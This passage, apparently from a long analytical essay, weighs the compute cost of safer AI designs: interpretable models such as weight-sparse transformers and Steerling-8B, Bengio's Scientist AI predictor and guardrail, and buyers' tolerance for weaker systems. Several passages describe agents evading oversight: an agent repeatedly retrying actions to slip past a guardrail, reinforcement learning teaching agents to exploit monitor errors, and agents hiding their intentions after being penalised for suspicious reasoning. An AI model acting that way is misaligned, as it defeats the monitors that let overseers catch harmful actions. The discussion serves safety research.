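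The Anthropic team later became more pessimistic about the measure. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active, especially if the design encourages strong activations to have a clear meaning. SoLU therefore lost almost no performance, but it improved readability only partially, and probably by less than the rise from 35% to 60% suggests.

Elhage and colleagues insisted on matching the performance of ordinary models because they doubted that companies would accept anything less. Training a large model already cost millions of dollars in 2022, and they thought that asking a company to spend millions more for the same performance would be "a tough sell", even if the model became far easier to read.

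### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers accepted a far larger loss of performance to make their models more thoroughly readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

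They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could still perform it with everything else frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which suggests the model was using it.

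The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model picks the matching closing mark.

Another circuit computes how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Predicting a new failure is a harder test of understanding than finding a plausible label for a neuron.

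Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else.

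The researchers see considerable room for improvement, because many neurons in their models do nothing and their software still processes most of the zeros. But even a chip built for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring that can connect any unit to any other. The researchers therefore expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and think they are unlikely to reach the frontier.

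### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs claims to have avoided that tradeoff at a much larger scale with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. It is a *diffusion* language model, which fills in blanks in a block of text instead of always writing the next word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made it readable.

They first built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". They then inserted a *concept module* between the main network and the layer that chooses words. The module rebuilds the network's internal state as a sum, so the score of each possible word splits exactly into three parts:

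score = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + remainder.

The model learned the discovered concepts, about 100,000 of them, without labels. An engineer can see which concepts raised a word's score and can strengthen or suppress them without retraining.

Together, the concepts account for about 88% of the total size of these contributions, including the discovered concepts, whose meaning someone still has to work out. The team could have made it 100% by removing the remainder, but they kept it because removing it reduced the model's capability too much. As with Anthropic's rescaling step, the model became competitive by keeping a channel that people cannot read. The sum also covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that "state elections" raised the score of a word, but not how the layers below computed that state elections were relevant.

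### How competitive Steerling-8B is

The company most prominently compares Steerling-8B with open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' shorter account of the same work, reports that Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven tests and describes it as within about 10% of those models. That is roughly right, since those models average 57.8.

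The individual results are less favorable. Steerling-8B has a higher average score than LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), which each used about twice its compute. Its lead over both comes entirely from one test of school mathematics, on which it scored 44.4 against their 13.1 and 17.4. Without that test, it trails both by one to two points. Madsen and colleagues added mathematical text late in training to improve such scores, so the lead is weak evidence about the concept module. LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, averaged 61.8 with about twice Steerling-8B's compute, and OLMo 2 7B reached 67.3 with about four times. All four rivals were far behind the frontier by 2026.

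A better test of how much the module handicaps a model is to train the same model with and without it. Madsen and colleagues did this with two kinds of small model, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report a "small, fixed" handicap that does not grow with scale.

They express this handicap as a difference in *loss*, a measure of prediction error, which can make a large compute multiple look small. In their ordinary next-word models, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.06. If the readable models improve at the same rate, one whose loss is 5% higher needs

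1.05^(1/0.06) ≈ 2.3

times as much compute to catch up. At 10% higher, it needs 4.9 times as much. The matched comparisons also stopped about a thousand times short of the compute used for Steerling-8B, so the size of the handicap at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, outside researchers (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) found that Steerling-8B's predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of its 33,000 labelled concepts. That is still too many for a person to inspect for each word, but cutting the number to 16 hurt performance.

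They also trained tiny models on children's stories. A model that could use only labelled concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary one. Adding an unlabelled channel closed most of the gap. However, among the four readable designs they tested, changing a concept had the weakest average effect on the next word in the version modelled on Steerling, though it could still suppress a group of related words almost completely. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to intervene on that version differently, and one of the other designs was their own.

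The best readable model that Barbiero and colleagues tested was nearly as good as an ordinary one, but only with its unlabelled channel on. With the channel off, it did about as badly as the model that used labelled concepts alone. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design.

### What the multiples mean in months

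The delay formula converts these handicaps into time. The table uses the best guess of 50 and the low estimate of 10 for *g*, the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier. For SoLU without rescaling, it assumes that a developer makes up the difference with a larger model and increases the training data in proportion.

| Design | Compute multiple *k* | Delay at *g* = 50 | Delay at *g* = 10 |
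|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with rescaling | About 1 | Negligible | Negligible |
| SoLU without rescaling | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Steerling-8B, if its loss is 5 to 10% higher (hypothetical) | 2.3 to 4.9 | 2.5 to 5 months | 4 to 8 months |
| Weight-sparse transformers | 100 to 1,000 | 14 to 21 months | 24 to 36 months |

The formula that puts a traceable, sparse network 14 to 21 months behind leaves out running costs, so the delay may sound more tolerable than it is. An answer that costs one cent from an ordinary model would cost between one and ten dollars from a sparse one, a far larger increase than when a smaller model reasons for longer. The estimate also depends on someone being able to train a sparse model at the frontier's scale, which nobody has come close to doing.

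### Why small experiments may mislead

The SoLU results are a reason for caution about making larger networks readable. SoLU's benefit held steady in models with 1 to 40 layers, but was less than half as large at 64 layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent subtler ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that something about deep networks weakens the effect.

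Training Steerling-8B at full scale exposed problems that small trials had not revealed. In the trials, gradually hiding more of the text during training helped slightly. In the full run, the same schedule hid so much text that the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak. The labelled and discovered concepts also began to overlap late in training. A further stage of training restored much of the lost knowledge. Developers of ordinary models can draw on years of shared experience to avoid such mistakes, but developers of a new design have to discover them in full-scale training runs.

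Scale can also help. The concept module makes up 89% of the smallest model and 4% of Steerling-8B, and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model. That projection assumes 33,000 labelled concepts would still be enough, which is doubtful for a system that does original mathematics. Madsen and colleagues also found that their measures of readability improved with compute.

When Gao and colleagues made sparse models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models became both more capable and more readable. But the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also raised the possibility that very capable models do complex things in ways that have no simple description. If so, more compute would not make those models readable.

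### Uses that do not require a competitive model

A readable model that is too weak to replace ordinary AI may still be a useful complement to it. The most developed use is studying the readable model to learn about ordinary ones, much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about other animals. This works only if both kinds of network solve problems in similar ways, and there is some evidence that they do. The long lists that caused errors in OpenAI's sparse model also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Other researchers have begun to use the sparse model too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the model's surviving weights each have a meaning that people can state, far more than in ordinary models.

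A research instrument does not need to nearly match conventional models, but a good one may still take a lot of compute to train. Gao and colleagues would like to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. They estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as conventional models of equal capability, so a sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would take roughly 400 to 4,000 times as much as Steerling-8B.

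Sparse models could also help researchers understand ordinary ones. OpenAI's team trained a sparse model alongside a small ordinary model, using simple mathematical maps to translate activations between them at each layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on punctuation in code.

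Explaining all of a frontier model this way would need a sparse partner of similar ability, which is not feasible. Gao and colleagues instead propose training the partner only on a narrow set of situations, such as those involving deception or refusals, so that it would need to match the ordinary model only in those situations. This is probably the most valuable use for safety, because it would help people check the systems that companies deploy. So far the evidence comes from preliminary tests on a four-layer model.

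Both uses largely avoid the trap, because rivals have little reason to copy a method that makes models hundreds of times more expensive. However, what researchers learn about ordinary networks could still help someone improve those networks.

Guide Labs hopes to sell readable models as products. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes that an auditor find the concepts and training documents behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and then suppress those concepts. This kind of control, called steering, was unreliable at first. Late in Steerling-8B's initial training, about a third of the concepts tested never responded to steering, and asking for a topic in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency than steering did. Additional training on steering improved the results without a clear loss of capability.

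A readable model might find buyers where the law requires companies to explain their decisions. A bank that must give reasons for refusing a loan may be unable to use an opaque model, however capable. The readable model would then compete only with the other systems the bank is allowed to use, perhaps a simple statistical formula, and would not need to come close to the most capable models. Guide Labs launched a product called Clarity in June 2026, which suggests that the company expects demand but doesn't show that customers are buying it.

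A regulator might still not accept the explanations. Steerling-8B's list of relevant training documents comes from a search for similar text, and Madsen and colleagues say it is not a causal account of why the model gave its answer. The breakdown by concept is exact arithmetic, but a rule that requires the real reasons behind a decision might also require an explanation of the layers below.

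## Scientist AI: from a check on other systems to a rival agent

Guide Labs and OpenAI's sparse-model team changed how a network is built so that people could interpret it, whereas Yoshua Bengio wants to change what it learns to do. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no aims of its own. He first presented it mainly as a check on AI companies' systems, but he now also wants to turn it into an agent that could compete with them. The agent faces the competitiveness trap much more directly than the check does.

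### How the predictor would learn

Bengio blames both stages of ordinary training for the unwanted goals of current models. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, including their drive to preserve themselves, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for results or approval. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said Scientist AI would avoid both problems by changing only the format of the data and the training objective. It could use the same text, network architectures and optimisation methods as today's models.

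The process starts with software that labels almost everything people have written as a *communication act*, in the form "someone said X", with the source and date. It uses a different format for facts, such as verified proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements. Engineers would choose one format for each source, so nobody has to judge every sentence. The factual examples are useful mostly because they teach the model the factual format. People can then use that format to ask about politics or psychology, where verified facts are scarce, and get the model's estimate of the truth instead of what a person would say.

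Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a certain kind of product are safe. Makers of safe products call them safe 95% of the time, and makers of unsafe ones do so 80% of the time. A model that imitates companies will call these products safe about 90% of the time. Scientist AI should instead treat the company's statement as evidence and apply Bayes' rule:

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.73.

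The assurance raises the probability only from 70% to 73%, because companies with unsafe products say nearly the same thing.

The *predictor* is a network trained to estimate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from combining some starting assumptions with all the data. For harder questions, a component called the *explainer* proposes hypotheses in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates how likely they are and averages over them. When the data record that someone wrote X, the explainer must include "X is true" among its hypotheses, so the predictor has to assign that claim a probability. If many people say the Earth is flat, the better explanation is that they share a false belief, because that explanation also fits the rest of the data.

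The remaining ingredient is *consequence invariance*: training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its predictions. Bengio compares this to a climate model, whose forecast doesn't depend on whether people will react to it sensibly. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict, for instance by killing everyone. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data. It could still predict the effects of an action, or of its own answers, but no training signal would favour one effect over another.

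Ordinary software, called the scaffold, controls how the predictions are used. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of harm compared with giving no answer. It measures the increase in log-odds, ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability of harm. An answer that raises *q* from 1% to 2% adds 0.7, and one that raises it from 1% to 10% adds 2.4, so a threshold of 1 would allow the first answer and block the second. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold.

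### What the June 2026 paper proves

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. Their main result sets an upper limit:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The definition of *R* groups all possible predictors by their distance from the training target. *R* is the largest share of any group that would be dangerous if networks started out at random, and *C* is the most that training can multiply it. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the limit is 100% and the result is useless.

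The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on the arguments that both factors are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor wrongly approves 50 steps, and a random predictor has a one in ten chance of approving each. The chance that it approves all 50 is 1 in 10^50. For *C*, they rely on consequence invariance. Since nothing in training rewards effects on the world, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

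These arguments are reasonable, but they don't show that either number is small for a real network. The calculation for *R* assumes that the errors are roughly independent, but a single mistake about how a virus spreads might lead a predictor to approve all 50 steps. The paper also requires that nobody has slanted the data or the starting assumptions towards a harmful outcome. It specifies what the labelling of text must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for achieving it.

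The result applies only to hidden goals that arise in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, dangers that the data don't reveal, questions designed to trick the system, or interactions between several predictors. The predictor could still be used inside an agent, but the result doesn't show that such an agent would be safe.

LawZero says in a statement about its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This claim is narrower than saying that the alignment tax is zero. The paper argues that the training that makes predictions honest also makes dangerous deception unlikely. It doesn't show that an honest predictor would be as useful as an ordinary model trained with the same computing power, and Bengio and colleagues say that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions.

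### The change in strategy

Bengio's launch post, *Introducing LawZero*, described a "completely non-agentic" system without memory. Its main safety use was as a guardrail that would reject another AI's proposed action if it estimated that the action was likely to cause harm. The post also named safe agents as a later aim, so the change since then is partly one of emphasis. Bengio now says he could have explained the plan better.

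Wiblin says the main practical objection to Scientist AI until recently was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI wasn't one. Bengio accepts that the world is demanding and building agents. His answer is to ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action that scores well.

Critics had already worried that a predictor would be too easy to convert in this way. An agent that searches hard for high-scoring actions will tend to find the ones whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Bengio would use the same network as both agent and guardrail and train the two together, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit uncertain harm estimates. The system would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is and refuse to act on unreliable ones. He says similar mathematics will give the agent a similar guarantee. The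 June paper doesn't include that argument, and LawZero says agents are a direction of its current research.

Building an agent also gives up part of the original safety case. In an overview on its research page, LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. An agent needs some of all three, so the new design relies on the scaffold to supply the goals and actions in a form that people can inspect.

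The guardrail remains the first product. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) present the predictor as one safeguard among several. In their example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system then follows fixed rules to install the patch, ask a person or fall back on something safer.

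### How capable a guardrail has to be

A guardrail complements the AI that customers already use, so they don't have to replace it. The leading companies already run monitors and could add another without rebuilding their models. Bengio thinks this makes adoption much more likely, because these companies are so focused on competing that they are shorter of attention than of money. How strong a guardrail must be depends mainly on the agent it checks, which must not be able to get past it.

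Bengio gives two different indications of where that limit lies. He says a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also criticises today's small monitors because a smarter agent could find loopholes in them. When Wiblin suggested that an equally capable guardrail would double the computing power needed, Bengio said this was roughly right.

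The delay formula shows how much that choice matters. The table assumes that a company pays for the guardrail out of a fixed training budget, that both models are equally efficient, and that effective compute at the frontier grows 50-fold a year.

| Guardrail's training compute relative to the agent's | Delay to the agent | How far the guardrail trails the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.1 months | Level |
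| One-tenth | 9 days | 7 months |
| One-hundredth | 1 day | 14 months |

A small guardrail hardly slows the company down, but it is only as capable in general as an agent from many months earlier. Specialising in detecting harm may make up for some of this gap, but probably not all of it indefinitely, so the guardrail has to keep improving as agents do. Premise 3, that a safer system needs frontier work, therefore applies to the guardrail too, though less strictly than to a substitute.

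An agent can also get past a guardrail by trying repeatedly. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that tries a thousand unrelated ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A company that investigates the first blocked action is much safer, because the agent would then have to succeed on its first attempt. The Hugging Face attack is a discouraging example, because OpenAI missed the early warnings.

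Bengio concedes that no guardrail will hold against an agent trained specifically to beat it, which is why he wants to train the two together. But LawZero can't do that when the agent belongs to another company. If the company rewarded its agent for getting actions approved, reinforcement learning could teach the agent to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. OpenAI's researchers saw something similar. When they penalised agents for suspicious reasoning, the agents stopped revealing their intentions. To prevent this kind of learning, developers would have to keep the guardrail's verdicts out of training, and outsiders would struggle to check that they had.

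Even a fairly weak guardrail is valuable if it fails in different cases from the other safeguards. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic, which, as he understood it, had its Mythos model monitor itself because weaker models did the job less well. If the company doesn't trust Mythos to act, it has little reason to trust Mythos as the judge. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much depends on safeguards failing independently. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same ones.

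Scientist AI's unusual training objective is a reason to expect it to fail in different ways from the systems it checks. It would be less independent of those systems if LawZero built the first guardrail by fine-tuning another developer's model, which is one of its plans.

### Making riskier systems easier to sell

Wiblin suggested that banks and armed forces hold back from using agents because they can't rely on the agents to avoid disastrous actions. Bengio expects these institutions to be natural early markets for Scientist AI. He also expects reliability to become a crucial selling point for agents in general, which would push companies to add guardrails that people trust.

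A good guardrail would then remove one of the main reasons not to buy the agent it checks. Suppose it blocks 90% of an agent's harmful actions, and a bank responds by giving its agents ten times as much sensitive work. The bank still gains, because it gets ten times as much of this work done and suffers only as many harmful actions as before. The agent's maker earns far more money to spend on its next model, and people outside the bank bear the added risk from faster AI progress.

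How serious this is depends on what currently limits the use of agents. A guardrail could add a great deal to sales if the main limit is fear of accidents, but it will add little if the limit is price or lack of skill. Bengio hopes that guardrails will reduce the risk enough to allow more time for the agent version, but they won't if companies respond by moving faster.

The techniques would probably help rivals less than the extra sales would, because a better estimate of harm doesn't make a model much more capable. The general predictor behind the guardrail could help them more. LawZero expects it to speed up research by generating hypotheses in fields from medicine to cybersecurity, and a system that does this well could presumably speed up AI research too.

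On balance, the guardrail still looks like the better way to avoid the competitiveness trap. It can reduce some risk at each company that installs it, whereas the agent has to win a large share of the market before it displaces any dangerous systems.

### Money and experiments

By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio said he was negotiating with governments for much more. He thought a convincing demonstration would cost hundreds of millions and training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. He said that his "little nonprofit" could not train the agent version at a competitive scale, so companies, governments or donors would have to.

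More support has arrived since. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, but did not state the amount. In September, Canada and Germany promised what LawZero describes as up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), from the Canadian news site BetaKit, reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* also mentions a major grant from the Gates Foundation. The total is enough for the demonstration Bengio described, but not for the full-scale model.

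In one planned experiment, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch. It would compare the honesty and capability of each with those of an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. This is the right comparison for finding the design's compute multiple, which nobody yet knows. But experience with SoLU and Steerling-8B suggests that a small multiple at this size might not stay small in a frontier model.

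The other experiment fine-tunes existing models with the new objective. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than training from scratch and gives a more capable system, but only training from scratch can provide the mathematical guarantee. Bengio hopes to show that deception falls steadily as fine-tuning continues, without loss of capability.

The second part is hard to measure. His team found that most open-weight models score lower on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, and he suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. A lower score could therefore reflect a real alignment tax or just lost test preparation. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same amount of ordinary text would help to separate the two, since that copy should lose only the test preparation.

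Bengio calls his plan "anytime", meaning that LawZero should have something useful to offer however little time remains. The labelling software and a small guardrail come early, and an agent with strong guarantees may take years. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Whether it could be more capable

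Bengio expects Scientist AI to be better than an ordinary model given the same data and computing power. Its hypotheses have to be consistent with one another, which should reduce plausible nonsense in its reasoning. It would also learn causes, and models that capture how the world works tend to cope better when circumstances change. If he is right, the alignment tax is negative, and the design could spread, as RLHF did, and speed up AI progress.

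Wiblin doubted this because he would expect companies to be putting more money and people into the design if it really were more capable. Bengio replied that the companies didn't yet understand the idea, and admitted that he hadn't published the mathematics. He added that companies competing fiercely focus entirely on small improvements to the method they already use. A new method would require people and code as well as money.

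That reply is plausible, and companies do overlook good ideas, but its first part has been getting less convincing since the paper came out in the summer of 2026. If the leading companies still show no interest after LawZero publishes head-to-head results, that will be stronger evidence against the claim.

There are also technical reasons for doubt. Wiblin recalled that models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and became practical agents only after much more training. Bengio, who opposes reinforcement learning, would replace that training with records of what agents did and what happened next. Those records can come from any agent, but if the best ones come from agents that competitors trained with reinforcement learning, Scientist AI may tend to gain new skills later than its rivals. It would also need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from new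 experience, at least until researchers find better ways for models to keep learning.

Consequence invariance would also restrict ordinary product development. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between versions of the predictor based on their results after release. Many software companies do this by trying two versions on customers and keeping the more successful one. A company that was falling behind its competitors could quietly start doing the same with Scientist AI, and customers might notice only that the product had improved. Language-model agents lost much of their expected safety advantage in a similar way, when developers added training on outcomes.

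### An earlier attempt that stayed small

Conjecture, a London company founded by the AI researcher Connor Leahy, had proposed its own safer paradigm in *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023). The proposal described systems whose reasoning would resemble a person's. A system that played chess well, for example, would do so for much the same reasons as a strong human player. Engineers would assemble these systems from simpler parts, minimize the computation that nobody understood, and keep the systems' abilities within a roughly human range. A powerful but limited system of this kind could then help solve the harder problems of alignment.

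Conjecture admitted that its approach was a slower path to AGI. It compared the prevailing approach to AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, and its own to Deep Blue. Deep Blue was an earlier program that needed a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker. Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. This limited how much its work could help those companies, but it also made the proposal hard to evaluate.

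Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Cognitive Emulation* immediately raised the competitiveness problem. One asked whether the systems could compete with ordinary deep learning and, if not, whether the plan depended on lawmakers banning the alternatives. Another thought Conjecture should have started seven years earlier. A third argued that small organisations do the most good by making parts that others can add to their systems, whereas this plan would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. A fourth defended the plan as the kind of long shot that a field tends to neglect.

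A year later, the company had about 20 people, according to Leahy (2024) in *Conjecture*. Conjecture later described its work more modestly, as models trained for specific tasks and components that automate a business's existing workflows. That may be a sensible product, but it doesn't replace general-purpose AI. Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

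LawZero has avoided some of these weaknesses. It publishes its theory, reuses standard training methods, and can offer a guardrail to companies that will never adopt its agent. Dung and Mai, who assessed the 2025 version of Scientist AI, were less sure how well it would combine with existing methods and thought this needed substantial research.

Timing is still a serious problem. If LawZero could afford a hundredth of the frontier's computing power, its best model would be about 14 months behind, even if its design were as efficient as everyone else's. Wiblin also feared that the leading companies were moving too fast to absorb good results from LawZero. Bengio shares that concern, but he hopes that strong evidence, public pressure and legal liability would get the companies' attention, and he argues that even a 1% chance of human extinction justifies trying.

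Wiblin gave the best case for spending the effort elsewhere. He said many safety researchers think there is a 50% chance of disaster and that patching the worst faults of current systems could reduce it to 10%. A better design that eliminated the remaining 10% would then be worth only a quarter as much. Bengio answered that the world can afford both, since his approach costs a small fraction of what companies spend. That is a fair answer about money, but skilled safety researchers are scarcer.

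### Who else might adopt it

A company that leads with the current method has a lot to lose by moving a fifth of its staff to an unproven one. Wiblin suggested that a company far behind might find the gamble more attractive. A new design with a 10% chance of success is a good bet for a company with a 2% chance of winning by the usual route, but a foolish one for a company with a 50% chance. Bengio found the idea plausible, though neither named a candidate. Such a company would also have to raise billions while it was losing. If it succeeded, the former leaders might copy the design, or might cut corners to catch up.

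Bengio prefers a coalition of countries. A company that makes AI safer captures only part of the benefit, while governments are supposed to care about the rest. He imagines perhaps ten countries, democracies at first, signing a treaty to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. Each would verify that the others were complying. Countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia would struggle to beat the leading American companies at building the same kind of AI, but might have a chance with a different design that those companies are neglecting. Safety technology would also give them something to bargain with.

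Wiblin objected that the members might use their combined power to oppress other countries, or that one of them might seize control. Bengio thinks a group is harder to corrupt than a single government if the treaty is clear about its purpose. A coalition would also be one more competitor for the countries and companies outside it. In the race models, adding a competitor usually increases the danger unless its rivals would be fairly content to see it win.

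A coalition might not have to win the market. Bengio says governments are reluctant to regulate because they fear their own companies will fall behind. If someone had demonstrated a safe and capable design, a government could require equivalent safety at less economic cost. For this, Scientist AI would have to be good enough for lawmakers to consider it a realistic alternative, which is probably easier than being good enough for customers to choose it unprompted.

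Canada and Germany have taken a small step in this direction. In February 2026 they signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026), and the joint funding followed seven months later. They are partly motivated by a wish to depend less on foreign technology, which could make them willing to accept a somewhat weaker system. So far they have announced money for research and computing, a much smaller commitment than running their public services on the resulting system.

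## What capability gaps buyers accept

LawZero's agent, like any safer substitute, needs customers who will choose it over a more capable rival. How much less capable it can be depends on what buyers lose when a system fails, how much money they save, and how much they personally value the added safety. Sales figures are a fair guide to how buyers weigh failures against price, but a much poorer guide to how they value safety, because the weaker models that sell well are cheaper and have not been shown to be safer.

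### A rule for choosing the weaker system

Suppose a buyer gains *V* when a system completes a task and nothing when it fails. The stronger system succeeds at a rate *r*_strong and costs *c*_strong per task, while the weaker one succeeds at *r*_weak and costs *c*_weak. Let *S* be the private value of the weaker system's safety, the most the buyer would pay per task for that safety alone. The buyer does better with the weaker system if

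(*c*_strong − *c*_weak) + *S* > (*r*_strong − *r*_weak) × *V*.

Suppose one system succeeds on 85% of tasks and another on 65%, at illustrative costs of $1 and $0.10 per task. The weaker system saves 90 cents per task but loses a fifth of *V* on average, so even if *S* is zero, it is the better buy whenever a success is worth less than $4.50. A company that gains 50 cents from each correctly sorted email should choose the weaker system, because the extra failures cost an average of only 10 cents per email. A law firm that gains $50 from each successful search would lose an average of $10 per search to save 90 cents, so it should choose the stronger system.

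If both systems cost the same, the buyer must value safety at more than a fifth of what a success is worth to choose the safer one. That is 10 cents per task for the email company and $10 for the law firm. If the safer system costs more to run, as the sparse readable models would, *S* must also cover the extra cost.

Dividing the left side by *V* gives the reliability gap a buyer will accept. A saving of 90 cents offsets a gap of 20 percentage points when a success is worth $4.50, but only one point when it is worth $90.

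A failure often costs the buyer more than the value of the missed success. If a wrong answer also does damage *L*, *V* + *L* replaces *V* in the rule. The email company would be indifferent between the two systems if each mistake cost $4 to fix.

Checking and retrying can help the weaker system. If checking an answer costs *v* and each attempt is independent, the average cost of a correct answer is (*c* + *v*) / *r*. In the example, the weaker system is cheaper if a check costs less than about $2.83. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks a skill will keep failing.

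### What developers bought in 2025

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Switching models is easy there, so its customers should respond to price and performance more than most buyers do.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used benchmark scores and OpenRouter's usage and price data from May to September 2025 to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Weighted by usage, the open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science and cost about 16% as much. Closed models still accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue.

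Many customers chose closed models that had lower benchmark scores and higher prices than open ones, so those figures may not mean that buyers will reject a 10% shortfall even at a sixth of the price. Qwen 235B, an open model, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test (75% against 67%) and on a coding test. It cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but GPT-4.1 got far more use. After adjusting for price and, in most versions of the analysis, benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models got 63 to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. They calculated that switching to better and cheaper open models would have saved buyers about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, though they extrapolated this from a platform with roughly 1% of that market.

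So buyers were paying for something that benchmarks and prices leave out. It could be reliability, habit, a trusted brand, or avoiding the trouble of changing software that already works. Under the choice rule, someone who paid $2.00 instead of $0.18 per million tokens valued those things at $1.82 or more. A safety-minded developer might be able to sell trust at a similar premium. But a newcomer couldn't rely on buyers' habits or on software they had already built around its product.

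*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined the capability of the models developers used. It matched usage on OpenRouter to an index of model intelligence from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, with 87% of tokens covered, and confirmed many of its findings with company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 70, but the median token came from a model scoring 44, and 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 60 or less.

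The gap varied with the type of work. The average score was 51 for programming, 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. Developers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation.

Prices also give a rough market value for capability. In Demirer and colleagues' main regressions, each extra index point was associated with a price about 3 to 5% higher. Compounded, this means a model ten points behind would sell for roughly 25 to 40% less. These patterns in list prices don't show what any individual buyer would accept.

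They also found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones at the same level of intelligence, so a customer who is content with last year's capability can already get it cheaply. A safer model that trails the frontier has to compete with these open models too, and if it is priced like a closed model, its customers must be willing to pay about ten times as much for the same capability.

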